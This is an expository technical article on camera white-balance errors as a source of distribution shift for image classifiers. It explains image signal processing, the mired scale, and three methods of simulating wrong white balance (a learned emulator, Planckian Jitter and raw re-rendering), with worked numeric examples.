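# Camera White-Balance Errors as a Source of Distribution Shift for Image Classifiers

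## How a camera sets the colors of a photograph

White balance is the step in which a digital camera rescales the red, green and blue channels of an image so that white and gray objects look neutral. Light sources differ in color. A sheet of paper reflects far more red and far less blue under a tungsten bulb than it does at noon. Human vision compensates for most of that difference, but a camera has to estimate the color of the light and correct for it. When the estimate is wrong, the whole photograph takes on a tint, or color cast.

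Such a cast can change the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) rendered two versions of one scene that differed only in white balance. They ran both through ResNet-50, a widely used neural network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The network labeled one version "bee" and the other "rapeseed".

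Afifi and Brown connect such failures to the training data. People tend to throw away photographs with strong color casts, so web collections hold mostly well-balanced pictures, and a network trained on them has seen few badly balanced ones. This argument rests on how people choose photographs, not on a count of the casts in ImageNet. One possible remedy is to train the network on the most damaging white balance that a search can find for each picture. The central question is whether such training also protects a classifier from the differences between real cameras, whose sensors and processing give the same scene different colors even when every camera's white balance is correct.

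### From the sensor to the finished photograph

The image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware and software that turn a sensor's readings into a finished photograph. Each camera maker builds its own, but researchers work with a representative sequence of steps, which *Image Color Correction, Enhancement, and Editing* (Afifi, 2021) describes in detail.

Every element of the sensor sits under a red, green or blue filter, and its reading rises in proportion to the light that reaches it. Because of thermal noise, an element in complete darkness still gives a positive reading. The ISP subtracts this "black level" and divides by the largest value the sensor can record, so that all readings lie between 0 and 1. It then fills in the two missing colors at each pixel from the neighboring pixels and reduces the noise. At this point the colors are still those of the raw image: numbers that depend jointly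 on the objects, the light and the sensor. If a single light illuminates the whole scene, the reading in channel $c$ is a simple product,

$$I_c = R_c \times \ell_c,$$

where $R_c$ is the contribution of the surface and $\ell_c$ is the color of the light as this sensor records it.

White balance divides out $\ell_c$. The ISP multiplies each channel by a gain, usually with the green gain fixed at 1:

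$$\begin{bmatrix} R' \\ G' \\ B' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} g_R & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & g_B \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} R \\ G \\ B \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix is diagonal, so it multiplies each channel by its own gain without mixing channels. One can find the gains by photographing a gray card and calculating the multipliers that make its three readings equal. *Linear Color*, an article on the photography blog Strolls with My Dog, gives gains of 1.9615 for red and 1.3336 for blue for one camera and one scene.

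Suppose, using round numbers close to these, that a white patch in daylight gives raw readings of 0.20 for red, 0.40 for green and 0.30 for blue. Gains of 2.0 for red and 1.33 for blue make it neutral. Now suppose that the camera instead uses gains meant for a tungsten lamp, say 1.25 for red and 2.4 for blue (also illustrative). These gains raise red only a little and blue a lot, because tungsten light is rich in red and poor in blue.

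| White patch in daylight | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| With daylight gains (2.0, 1, 1.33) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| With tungsten gains (1.25, 1, 2.4) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The patch now has almost three times as much blue as red. With only the standard encoding and no later color steps, its value on the 0-to-255 scale of a finished photograph is roughly (137, 170, 221) instead of the correct (170, 170, 170). The same error reduces red to 0.625 times its correct value and raises blue to 1.8 times its correct value in every pixel. A patch twice as bright would reach 1.44 in blue, and the ISP would have to cut it off at the maximum of 1.

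The next step depends on the light's color temperature, which is the temperature in kelvin (K) of a glowing black body whose color is closest to that of the light. Light with a low color temperature is orange, and light with a high one is blue. A tungsten lamp is near 2850 K and noon daylight is near 5500 to 6500 K. A camera's kelvin setting refers to the light that the gains are meant for, so the color cast is the opposite of what the number suggests. A daylight scene rendered at 2850 K turns blue because the gains compensate for an orange light that is absent.

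Kelvin is an awkward unit for comparing errors, because a step of 1,000 K is a large visible change among orange lights and a small one among blue lights. The mired scale corrects for this. It is one million divided by the color temperature,

$$M = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{T},$$

and equal steps on it are roughly equal visible changes. Afifi and Brown render images at 2850, 3800, 5500, 6500 and 7500 K, which convert to 351, 263, 182, 154 and 133 mired. The step from 2850 to 3800 K thus covers 88 mired, while the step from 6500 to 7500 K, slightly longer in kelvin, covers only 21. The two ends of the range lie 218 mired apart. Afifi and Brown, in *Supplementary Materials for What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, show a scene that a camera pipeline rendered at both ends: AlexNet, an older classifier, labeled one rendering "corn" and the other "packet".

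White balance makes neutral objects look neutral, but other colors still depend on the sensor. Zhao, Afifi and Brown (*Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences*, 2025) plot the raw values of one color chart under the same light for four Samsung phone cameras, and the values differ from sensor to sensor. The ISP therefore applies a full 3×3 color matrix, which mixes the channels and maps them to a standard color space. Together, the two steps are $\mathbf{M}(\mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{I})$, where $\mathbf{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of gains and $\mathbf{M}$ is the color matrix. Recent designs, such as the one in *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (Afifi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keep this form even where neural networks perform the later steps.

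One color matrix does not suit every light. In the common raw file format DNG, makers store matrices for two reference lights, $a$ and $b$, and software interpolates between them according to the inverse of the estimated color temperature $T$. Zhao and colleagues give the rule:

$$\mathbf{M} = \alpha\,\mathbf{M}_a + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{M}_b, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1/T - 1/T_b}{1/T_a - 1/T_b}.$$

Mired is proportional to inverse temperature, so this is linear interpolation on the mired scale. With reference lights at 2850 and 6500 K, the two matrices get nearly equal weights (0.49 and 0.51) for a 4000 K light. Interpolating in kelvin would give the tungsten matrix a weight of 0.68. In *Color conversion matrices in digital cameras*, Rowlands (2020) shows that traditional digital cameras instead combine channel multipliers with what he calls color rotation matrices. But when the matrix depends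 on the estimated light, a wrong estimate produces both wrong gains and a matrix calibrated for another light.

The remaining steps are meant more to improve the picture's appearance than to make it accurate. A tone curve redistributes brightness, typically adding contrast in the middle of the range and making the transition to white more gradual. The sRGB standard, the usual color encoding for cameras and screens, suggests a fixed curve, but Afifi notes that virtually no camera applies that curve alone, and some vary their curve across the picture. Lookup tables shift hues and saturation toward colors that the maker considers pleasing, and the photographer can often choose among several such styles. Afifi places the hue and saturation changes before the tone curve, while Afifi, Wang and colleagues place their color table after it. Finally, the camera stores the result with eight bits per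 channel, usually as a JPEG file, whose compression discards some fine detail. Classifiers normally receive this finished picture, called the sRGB image.

Color rendering here means everything the ISP does to color after white balance: applying a color matrix and a tone curve, and changing hue and saturation. Because several of these operations are nonlinear, rescaling the channels of a finished photograph does not properly remove a color cast.

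### How the camera estimates the light

Photographers can choose a white-balance preset to match the light. Serrano-Lozano, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Image Fusion for Multi-Illuminant White-Balance Correction*, list the standard presets as tungsten, fluorescent, daylight, cloudy and shade. The colors can be wrong if the photographer forgets to change the preset when the light changes. More commonly, the camera uses automatic white balance, in which the image signal processor (ISP) estimates the light from the raw image.

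The camera records only $I_c$ in the product $I_c = R_c \times \ell_c$, so the estimate has no unique answer. For example, a yellow wall in white light can produce the same readings as a white wall in yellow light. An estimator therefore needs an assumption about what scenes usually look like.

The gray-world method assumes that the colors of a scene average to gray. It takes the means of the three raw channels as the color of the light and chooses gains that make those means equal.

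Learned estimators replace this fixed assumption with training on raw images in which a color chart in the scene gave the true color of the light. *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (Afifi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with about 5,000 parameters. Its inputs are a histogram of red-to-green and blue-to-green ratios, the time of day and exposure data, and it outputs the same two ratios for the light. Its mean error on the paper's test photographs was 1.8 degrees, compared with 6.2 for gray-world. The error is the angle between the estimated and the true light, each taken as a vector of red, green and blue.

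Gray-world fails most obviously when one object color dominates the picture. If a field of rapeseed in bloom fills the frame, the average is yellow. The method treats the yellow as the color of the light and raises the blue gain, so the flowers lose color and a white shirt among them turns blue. Other methods based on simple statistics have the same problem. Afifi cites experiments by Zakizadeh and colleagues in which certain kinds of image were consistently hard for several such methods, including gray-world, one that uses the brightest value in each channel, and one that uses color differences across edges. A learned estimator can do better if its training images include similar scenes.

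When lights of different colors illuminate a scene, no single set of gains can correct the whole photograph, even if the camera estimates one of the lights perfectly. Conventional automatic white balance assumes one light source, as Serrano-Lozano and colleagues point out, but a room with a window and a ceiling lamp has two. Gains that suit the window leave the lamplit wall orange, gains that suit the lamp turn the area near the window blue, and a compromise leaves some cast in both places.

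Unusual light sources can also cause errors, because a learned estimator depends on the lights in its training data. Afifi, Zhao and colleagues report that existing datasets lacked non-standard lights such as colored LEDs, which they added to their own. Color temperature also describes these lights poorly, since a green or magenta lamp does not match the color of a black body at any temperature. According to Zhao and colleagues, an estimator trained on one camera's raw images also becomes unreliable on another camera, because the two record different raw values for the same light.

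### What counts as a white-balance error

A white-balance error occurs when an image is rendered with channel gains meant for a different light from the one in the scene. Four other things can look like this error or be described in the same terms, and experimental results for one do not necessarily apply to the others.

A white-balance error is a mismatch between the camera's gains and the light, so the same gains can be right at noon and wrong at dusk. A change in lighting is not an error if the camera corrects for it. When the sun goes behind a cloud, the light becomes bluer, the camera adjusts its gains, and white paper still looks white in the photograph. Shadows and contrast also change, and these changes may well cause a classifier to make mistakes, but the photograph has no color cast.

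Deliberately warm pictures are harder to tell from mistakes. Zhao and colleagues write that camera makers frequently bias white balance away from neutral to suit their taste or keep a house style. Human vision also adapts only partly to strongly colored light, so a sunset corrected to perfect neutrality looks unnatural. Afifi, Zhao and colleagues had a photographer choose a preferred white balance for every scene in their dataset, then showed 20 participants each choice paired with a neutral correction from a color chart. Participants picked the photographer's version as the more natural in 71.95% of trials. In these cases the camera may have estimated the light correctly and departed from neutral on purpose. But a classifier receives only pixels, and a strong intended cast could mislead it as much as an accidental one. The distinction matters mainly for deciding which rendering an experiment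 should treat as correct.

Color jitter randomly shifts or scales the color channels of training images, without modeling a camera, to make the network depend less on exact colors. Afifi and Brown object that it often produces colors that rarely occur in reality, such as green skin or purple grass. White-balance errors cover a much narrower range. Under ordinary lights, they mostly shift colors toward orange or blue, and the camera then applies its color matrix, tone curve and lookup tables to the shifted colors.

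Correctly balanced cameras can still render colors differently, and for the central question this is the most important difference to distinguish from a white-balance error. Afifi reproduces photographs of the same scene from three camera models, each with visibly different colors. Brown, in a tutorial on camera imaging, uses photographs from three cameras with the same aperture, shutter speed, ISO, white balance and picture style to illustrate the processing that each maker adds, the "secret recipe" of a camera. A white wall can be equally white in all such pictures while grass and skin come out differently. Adjusting the gains generally cannot turn one camera's picture into another's, because the cameras have different sensors, color matrices, curves and tables.

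### Terms for measuring robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model is trained on and the images it is later used on. White-balance errors cause one kind of shift for a network trained on well-balanced photographs, and switching to a new camera causes another, even when the white balance is correct.

To measure the effect of a shift, researchers need to specify which changes they have in mind. The perturbation set is the set of altered versions of an image against which they test or train a model. Afifi and Brown, for instance, generate ten versions of each test photograph from five color temperatures and two camera styles. Given such a set, there are two natural ways to score a classifier $f$ on $N$ photographs with $K$ renderings each. Let $x_{i,k}$ be rendering $k$ of photograph $i$, $y_i$ its correct label, and let the bracket $[\,\cdot\,]$ equal 1 if the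 statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{average-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,[f(x_{i,k}) = y_i],$$

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{k}\,[f(x_{i,k}) = y_i].$$

Average-case accuracy treats all renderings alike. Worst-case accuracy gives credit for a photograph only if the classifier labels it correctly under every rendering.

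Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. If a classifier is tested on ten renderings of each of 100 photographs and gets 900 of the 1,000 images right, its average-case accuracy is 90%. If the 100 mistakes are all ten renderings of ten photographs, its worst-case accuracy is also 90%. If every photograph is instead misclassified in exactly one rendering, its worst-case accuracy is zero. The average is the same, but only in the second case do the errors depend on color. Adding renderings to the perturbation set can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so worst-case figures from different sets are not directly comparable.

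Worst-case training builds the same idea into learning. It is a form of adversarial training, a technique that grew out of research on deliberate attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly in order to fool a network. Nobody attacks anything when a camera misjudges the light, though Afifi and Brown remark that the resulting failures look much like those from an attack that aims at any wrong answer. During training, the procedure looks through the perturbation set of each image for the rendering with the highest loss (the number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label), and then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on that rendering:

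$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{k}\; L\big(f_\theta(x_{i,k}),\, y_i\big).$$

Random augmentation would pick $k$ by chance, so much of the training might go to renderings that the network already handles well. Taking the maximum concentrates training on the renderings it handles badly, but requires evaluating several renderings for every update. Neither method covers renderings outside the set. If the set contains only different white balances from one ISP, it doesn't include the unfamiliar tone curve or color matrix of another camera, and whether robustness extends to those would have to be tested.

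## Simulating a wrong white balance in a finished photograph

Testing how white-balance errors affect a classifier requires labeled photographs that contain them. Researchers could make these by reprocessing raw images with the wrong gains, but ImageNet and most other labeled collections hold only finished sRGB images, many of them from unknown cameras. Afifi and Brown considered building a new labeled test set but judged the work enormous, since labeling every pixel of one image, as segmentation tests require, takes about 60 minutes. The practical alternative is to edit a finished photograph so that it looks as if the camera had used the wrong white-balance setting.

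### What a wrong setting does to the colors

Consider first the linear part of the pipeline. Let $\mathbf{D}$ be the diagonal matrix of correct gains and $\mathbf{C}$ the color matrix (written $\mathbf{M}$ earlier, a letter that will stand for a different matrix below). A pixel with raw values $\mathbf{I}$ leaves this stage as

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{I}.$$

With a wrong setting, the camera uses gains $\mathbf{D}'$ and, because the color matrix depends on the estimated light, usually a different matrix $\mathbf{C}'$ as well. The pixel then becomes $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{C}'\mathbf{D}'\mathbf{I}$. Solving the first equation for $\mathbf{I}$ and substituting gives

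$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{C}'\,\mathbf{D}'\,\mathbf{D}^{-1}\,\mathbf{C}^{-1}\,\mathbf{x}.$$

The inner product $\mathbf{D}'\mathbf{D}^{-1}$ is diagonal. In the earlier example of a daylight scene rendered with tungsten gains, its entries are 0.625, 1 and 1.8. But the color matrices on either side mix the channels, so the whole product is a full 3×3 matrix, even when $\mathbf{C}' = \mathbf{C}$. Take an invented but plausible color matrix whose rows each sum to 1, so that it leaves neutral colors neutral:

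$$\mathbf{C} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.6 & -0.5 & -0.1 \\ -0.2 & 1.5 & -0.3 \\ 0 & -0.5 & 1.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{D}'\mathbf{D}^{-1}\mathbf{C}^{-1} \approx \begin{bmatrix} 0.60 & -0.17 & -0.11 \\ 0.04 & 0.96 & -0.17 \\ 0.04 & 0.30 & 1.86 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The row sums of the second matrix are the factors by which a gray pixel's channels differ from their correct values: 0.32 for red, 0.84 for green, and 2.20 for blue. Scaling the three channels of the whole picture by these factors would give every gray the right cast, but not other colors. For example, a red object with linear values (0.40, 0.10, 0.08) should become (0.22, 0.10, 0.19), but channel scaling gives (0.13, 0.08, 0.18), with about 40% too little red.

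The encoding that follows is harmless as long as it is a pure power law. If the camera stores $y = x^{1/\gamma}$, then

$$(g\,x)^{1/\gamma} = g^{1/\gamma}\,x^{1/\gamma},$$

so a gain before the curve is still a gain after it, only closer to 1. With $\gamma = 2.2$, a gain of 1.8 turns into 1.31 and a gain of 0.625 into 0.81. For a camera with no color matrix and nothing but this curve, one could therefore simulate any wrong white balance by rescaling the channels of the finished photograph, apart from clipped values.

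Power laws are the only continuous curves with this property, and the S-shaped tone curves that cameras use to add contrast don't have it. For example, with the curve $s(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$, a gain of 1.8 before the curve multiplies the output by 2.84 if the original value is 0.2, but by 1.94 if it is 0.5, so no single multiplier is right for both tones. The lookup tables behind picture styles cause a similar problem, because they shift hue and saturation by amounts that depend on the color. Clipping also discards information, because different bright values that reach the maximum become identical in the finished photograph.

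*When Color Constancy Goes Wrong* (Afifi, Price and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which scaling the color channels fails to correct a photograph with the wrong white balance. The photograph contains two neutral objects, a white bridge and a gray patch on a color chart. The patch had RGB values of (76, 115, 185), and multiplying red by 1.51 and blue by 0.62 made it neutral at 115. The same multipliers turned the bridge orange, from (170, 201, 254) to (255, 201, 158). Multipliers chosen for the bridge left the patch blue, at (90, 115, 146). In the correct rendering, both objects were neutral. Undoing a standard gamma of 2.2 before scaling also left visible errors in the paper's examples. These examples remove a color cast, but adding one is the same problem in reverse.

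The correct photograph is not a purely physical reference either, because colors other than white still carry some effect of the light even when the estimate of white is perfect. *Multi-color balance for color constancy* (2021) points this out and proposes a method that uses several weighted matrices where ordinary white balance uses one. A simulator has to reproduce what cameras actually do to these colors, which is a reason to learn the change from examples.

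Another approach is to recover the raw image and render it again with the wrong white balance. Afifi describes a method by Kim and colleagues that estimates a camera's tone curve, then its white-balance and color matrices, and finally the mapping of colors that fall outside the sRGB range. This method requires calibration pictures from the same camera. Nguyen and Brown proposed storing the necessary data inside each JPEG file, but according to Afifi existing cameras do not provide that data. Neither method is much help for photographs from the web.

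### The white-balance emulator

Afifi and Brown's white-balance emulator learns from pairs of finished photographs how a wrong white balance changes colors. *Deep White-Balance Editing* (2020) describes it as an extension of a method by Afifi, Price and colleagues that removes color casts, adapted to add them instead.

The pairs come from raw photographs in two public collections made for research on light estimation. Each scene contains a color chart. Afifi, Price and colleagues processed the photographs in Adobe Camera Raw, the raw converter in Photoshop, using five white-balance presets and a range of picture styles. For the correct version, they set the white balance from the chart's gray patches and applied Adobe Standard, a style that does not depend on the camera. Afifi and Brown took 1,797 of these correct images. Each has ten counterparts, one for every combination of the five color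 temperatures (2850 to 7500 K) and two styles (Adobe Standard and Camera Standard), which makes 17,970 counterparts in total.

For each pair, they fit a function from the correct colors to the altered ones. A 3×3 matrix would be too simple, so they first expand the three values of a pixel into nine:

$$\varphi(R,G,B) = [\,R,\; G,\; B,\; RG,\; RB,\; GB,\; R^2,\; G^2,\; B^2\,]^T.$$

They then find the 3×9 matrix that minimizes the squared error over all pixels,

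$$\mathbf{M}_t = \arg\min_{\mathbf{M}}\; \big\|\, \mathbf{M}\,\varphi(\mathbf{I}_{\text{corr}}) - \mathbf{I}_t \,\big\|_F^2,$$

where $\mathbf{I}_{\text{corr}}$ contains the pixels of the correct image and $\mathbf{I}_t$ the pixels of its rendering at color temperature $t$. This is ordinary least squares, with 27 unknowns and as many equations per channel as the image has pixels. The squares let the effective gain change with brightness, and the products let it depend on the other channels. There is no constant term, so black stays black. For the original task of removing casts, Afifi tested eight such expansions and got the best results with eleven terms (these nine, the product $RGB$ and a constant). Expansions to 19 and 34 terms did worse, presumably because they fit individual photographs too closely.

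A new photograph has no counterpart, so the emulator borrows matrices from images with similar colors. It summarizes the colors of each image in a histogram with three layers. In the red layer, the coordinates of a pixel are $u = \log(R/G)$ and $v = \log(R/B)$. The green layer uses $\log(G/R)$ and $\log(G/B)$, and the blue layer $\log(B/R)$ and $\log(B/G)$. These ratios do not depend on how bright the pixel is, but brighter pixels count for more. With $y_i = \sqrt{R_i^2+G_i^2+B_i^2}$ as the weight of pixel $i$ and $\varepsilon$ as the width of a bin, the entry for layer $c$ is

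$$h(u,v,c) = \sqrt{\frac{H(u,v,c)}{\sum_{u',v'} H(u',v',c)}}, \qquad H(u,v,c) = \sum_i y_i\,\Big[\,|u_{c,i}-u| \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\text{and}\; |v_{c,i}-v| \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big].$$

The cast-removal method uses a histogram with three layers of 60×60 bins, or 10,800 numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the histograms differ most, reduces these to 55. Images of different things can be close in this space. For example, a dog on a lawn may well match a park bench on a lawn.

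The emulator computes the 55 numbers for the new photograph and finds the 25 nearest of the 1,797 stored images. If the distances are $d_1, \dots, d_{25}$, the neighbors get Gaussian weights, and the final matrix is the weighted average of theirs:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(-d_j^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_{k=1}^{25}\exp(-d_k^2/2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{M}}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{25}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{M}_t^{(j)}, \qquad \sigma = 0.25.$$

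The altered photograph is $\hat{\mathbf{M}}_t\,\varphi(\mathbf{I}_{\text{in}})$. Repeating the average for each combination of temperature and style gives all ten versions, and the search has to run only once.

Suppose that the average for 2850 K came out as this made-up matrix, with columns in the order of $\varphi$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{M}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.55 & -0.05 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.10 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.02 & 0.85 & 0.03 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.05 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.20 & 1.40 & 0 & 0 & -0.10 & 0 & 0 & -0.50 \end{bmatrix}.$$

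A beige pixel with values (0.60, 0.50, 0.40) expands to (0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.24, 0.20, 0.36, 0.25, 0.16). Its new red is 0.55 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.341. The other two rows give 0.462 for green and 0.560 for blue. On the 0-to-255 scale, the pixel changes from (153, 128, 102) to (87, 118, 143), a slate blue. The same matrix raises the blue of a middle gray by 30% but leaves the blue of pure white at 1, because the negative quadratic terms grow with brightness. A diagonal matrix would multiply both blue values by the same factor.

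In their supplementary materials, Afifi and Brown compare four emulated versions of one photograph with the corresponding Adobe Camera Raw renderings. The color differences range from 3.2 to 4.7 on the Delta E 2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The emulated pictures therefore look noticeably different from the real ones side by side, though the overall cast is similar. A systematic comparison over many photographs and cameras would be more informative than this single example.

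The choice of temperatures also affects what the emulator can be used to measure. Because the five settings are unevenly spaced in mired, they produce very uneven casts in a daylight scene:

| Setting | Mired | Gap from the setting above | Cast in a scene lit at 5500 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2850 K | 351 | | 169 mired toward blue |
| 3800 K | 263 | 88 | 81 mired toward blue |
| 5500 K | 182 | 81 | none |
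| 6500 K | 154 | 28 | 28 mired toward orange |
| 7500 K | 133 | 21 | 49 mired toward orange |

The first three settings span more than three quarters of the range. Five equally spaced settings with the same endpoints would put the middle three at about 3370, 4130 and 5330 K. In each style, an ordinary daylight photograph thus gets two renderings with a clear blue cast and three that are close to correct or slightly orange. An average over the ten versions gives a lot of weight to mild errors and includes no strong orange casts in daylight scenes.

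These numbers assume that the light of the scene is known, but it is not. The derivation above uses $\mathbf{D}$, the gains that the camera originally applied, and a correctly balanced photograph carries only indirect traces of them. A 2850 K setting is right for a picture taken under a tungsten lamp and should change almost nothing, but it should produce a strong blue cast in a picture taken at noon. The emulator can separate these cases only as far as indoor and outdoor pictures differ in color distribution. If the 25 neighbors include both, the averaged matrix will describe a cast somewhere in between. The label "2850 K" therefore describes an emulated image only roughly.

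### Planckian Jitter

*Planckian Jitter* (2022), by Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, describes a much simpler simulator that needs no example photographs. It calculates the color of a light from physics and then scales the image's color channels. Zini and colleagues designed it for self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels by learning to give similar outputs for differently altered versions of the same image. The usual alterations include strong color jitter, which they argue teaches the network to ignore color and hurts its performance on subjects such as birds and flowers.

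The method first draws a temperature $T$ between 3000 and 15,000 K. Planck's law gives the power that a black body at this temperature radiates at each wavelength $\lambda$:

$$\sigma_T(\lambda) = \frac{2\pi h c^2}{\lambda^5\left(e^{hc/(kT\lambda)}-1\right)},$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant, $c$ the speed of light and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. At 3000 K the formula gives about a quarter as much power in the blue, at 450 nanometers, as in the red, at 650. At 15,000 K it gives almost three times as much.

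Next, the method samples this spectrum from 400 to 700 nanometers in steps of 10 and converts it to the color that a standard human observer would see. It sets the lightness to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, so that the lights differ in color but not in intensity, and converts the result to sRGB values $\rho_R, \rho_G, \rho_B$. Each channel of the photograph is multiplied by its value:

$$I'_c = I_c\,\rho_c, \qquad c \in \{R,G,B\}.$$

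This assumes that the original light was white. A last step changes brightness and contrast with coefficients $c_B$ and $c_C$, both 0.8, where $\mu$ is the average over the image:

$$I'' = c_B\,c_C\,I' + (1-c_C)\,\mu(c_B\,I').$$

Here $T$ is the temperature of the light on the scene, which the camera fails to correct for, so low values make the picture orange. In the emulator, $t$ is the camera's setting, and low values make the picture blue. Planckian Jitter's range of 333 to 67 mired extends 179 mired toward orange and 87 toward blue from its white reference at 6500 K, which is almost the opposite of what the emulator does to a daylight scene.

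Planckian Jitter has the same limits as any channel scaling when used to model a camera. It would be about right for a camera with no color matrix and a power-law curve. Afifi and Brown make a similar point about diagonal correction of finished images, which they liken to multiplicative color jitter. Planckian Jitter restricts ordinary jitter to the colors of black bodies.

Zini and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet without labels, then trained a linear classifier on the networks' outputs for five other datasets. The last column shows the accuracy when the classifier received the outputs of two networks, one trained with each kind of jitter.

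| Dataset | Color jitter | Planckian Jitter | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 54.5% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| VegFru (vegetables and fruit) | 67.6% | 65.8% | 74.7% |
| T1K+ (textures) | 71.4% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| USED (social events) | 59.9% | 60.0% | 64.1% |
| Flowers-102 | 93.2% | 90.3% | 94.0% |

Planckian Jitter alone did better than color jitter on three datasets and worse on two, including flowers, where one would expect color to matter most. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are enough to recognize flowers at high resolution. At 32×32 pixels, Planckian Jitter did better, with 42.8% against 30.0% for color jitter. Most of that gain came from varying brightness and contrast, which alone gave 42.0%, rather than from simulated light. Combining two networks, one trained with each method, gave the best results on every dataset, and the gain was larger than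 from combining two networks trained with color jitter.

The networks trained with Planckian Jitter learned to use color. When Zini and colleagues converted the flower pictures to grayscale, these networks' accuracy fell from 89.0% to 21.4%, while accuracy with color jitter fell from 92.7% to 89.5%. When they changed the light in bird and vegetable pictures, accuracy with Planckian Jitter stayed nearly constant from 4000 to 14,000 K. That test used the same kind of simulated lights as training, so it gives little evidence about a camera whose ISP does more than scale channels.

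### Re-rendering from raw images

If raw images are available, one can run them through a converter with the wrong white-balance setting instead of approximating the error. The converter applies the white-balance gains to the sensor values, then applies the color matrix, tone curve and clipping in their proper order. Afifi and Brown built a test set this way because they considered it a weakness that their other tests used the emulator to alter both the training and the test images.

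They collected 518 raw photographs from three public collections, showing objects from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled pictures. They rendered the photographs in Adobe Camera Raw at different color temperatures and in two styles, then cropped pictures with several objects by hand, which gave 15,098 test images. They also rendered a version with automatic white balance as the well-balanced reference, and removed by hand the pictures in which automatic white balance had visibly failed.

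This is the most realistic of the three approaches, but it uses Adobe Camera Raw in place of the camera's own processing. Afifi and Brown state that the results are virtually identical. That is more plausible for the single-lens reflex cameras in the older collections than for recent phones, which may adjust tones differently in different parts of the picture. The number of scenes is also small, since thousands of renderings of 518 photographs contain much less variety in objects and backgrounds than the same number of separate photographs.

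| | White-balance emulator | Planckian Jitter | Re-rendering from raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | any sRGB photograph | any sRGB photograph | a raw file |
| Data needed | 1,797 images with ten renderings each, already processed | none | labeled raw photographs |
| Change in color | nonlinear, the same function for the whole picture | one multiplier per channel | gains on sensor values, then the full pipeline |
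| Picture style | two styles | not modeled | any style in the converter |
| Cost | 7.3 seconds on a processor or 1.0 on a graphics card for ten 12-megapixel versions | less than standard color jitter | conversion, storage and labeling |

The running times come from Afifi and Brown and from Zini and colleagues. Re-rendering raw images can take considerable storage. Afifi reports that the full-size version of the dataset behind the emulator took up about 1.14 terabytes before he reduced the images to 48.7 gigabytes. The emulator's users don't have to repeat that work, since Afifi and Brown have released their code. The emulator is the most realistic practical option for altering a large labeled collection, and a smaller set of re-rendered raw images can be used to check it. Planckian Jitter makes sense where speed matters more than fidelity to a camera.

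### Hard cases for the emulator

The emulator applies one function to the whole picture, so mixed lighting might seem to be beyond it. In fact this is one of the easier cases. For a pixel that receives light from a window and a lamp, Afifi writes the raw value as

$$I_c = R_c\,(\beta_1 \ell_{1,c} + \beta_2 \ell_{2,c}),$$

where the shares $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ vary across the picture. The camera's gains do not vary. A wrong setting multiplies every raw pixel by the same factors, whichever light falls on it, and a single function is the right form for this change. The likely source of error is the choice of neighbors, because the example photographs come from collections intended for scenes with one uniform light. A camera that balances different regions separately would be a real problem, since no single function can reproduce its mistakes.

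Clipped highlights are harder to recolor because different raw values can become the same white. At 2.5 times its brightness, the white patch in daylight from the earlier example has raw values of (0.50, 1.00, 0.75). If we ignore the color matrix and tone curve, daylight gains turn it pure white, while tungsten gains turn it cyan, with values of (0.63, 1, 1) after clipping. A lamp bright enough to saturate all three sensor channels has raw values of (1, 1, 1) and stays white under both settings because no gain is below 1. In the correctly balanced photograph, the patch and the lamp both have values of 255 in every channel, so the emulator has to give them the same new color. With the made-up matrix above, that color would be (0.60, 0.95, 1.00), a tint the real camera would not have given the lamp. This affects a small area of most photographs, but a picture with a large overexposed sky could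 look quite different from one with a real white-balance error.

The method also assumes that the input is correctly balanced. If a photograph already has an orange cast of 50 mired, a rendering meant to add 169 mired of blue will end up roughly 119 mired too blue, and one meant to add 49 mired of orange will end up near 99 mired too orange. The search makes this worse because all 1,797 stored images are correctly balanced, so a photograph with an orange cast will match scenes that contain a lot of orange, such as wooden interiors. The cast-removal method changes a correct photograph very little, because its examples include renderings that are already close to correct. To emulate errors in a collection of uncertain quality, one could remove existing casts first, but that step would add its own errors.

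The emulator cannot produce a clear green or magenta tint. All ten matrices for each stored image describe settings on the line from orange to blue, so averaging them cannot produce a clear shift in another direction. The "fluorescent" preset doesn't help because it is the 3800 K setting. Planckian Jitter has the same limitation because it only covers black bodies, but colored LEDs and some fluorescent tubes do cause green and magenta errors. Re-rendering from raw can reproduce these errors because it allows any gains, and ordinary color jitter reproduces them crudely.

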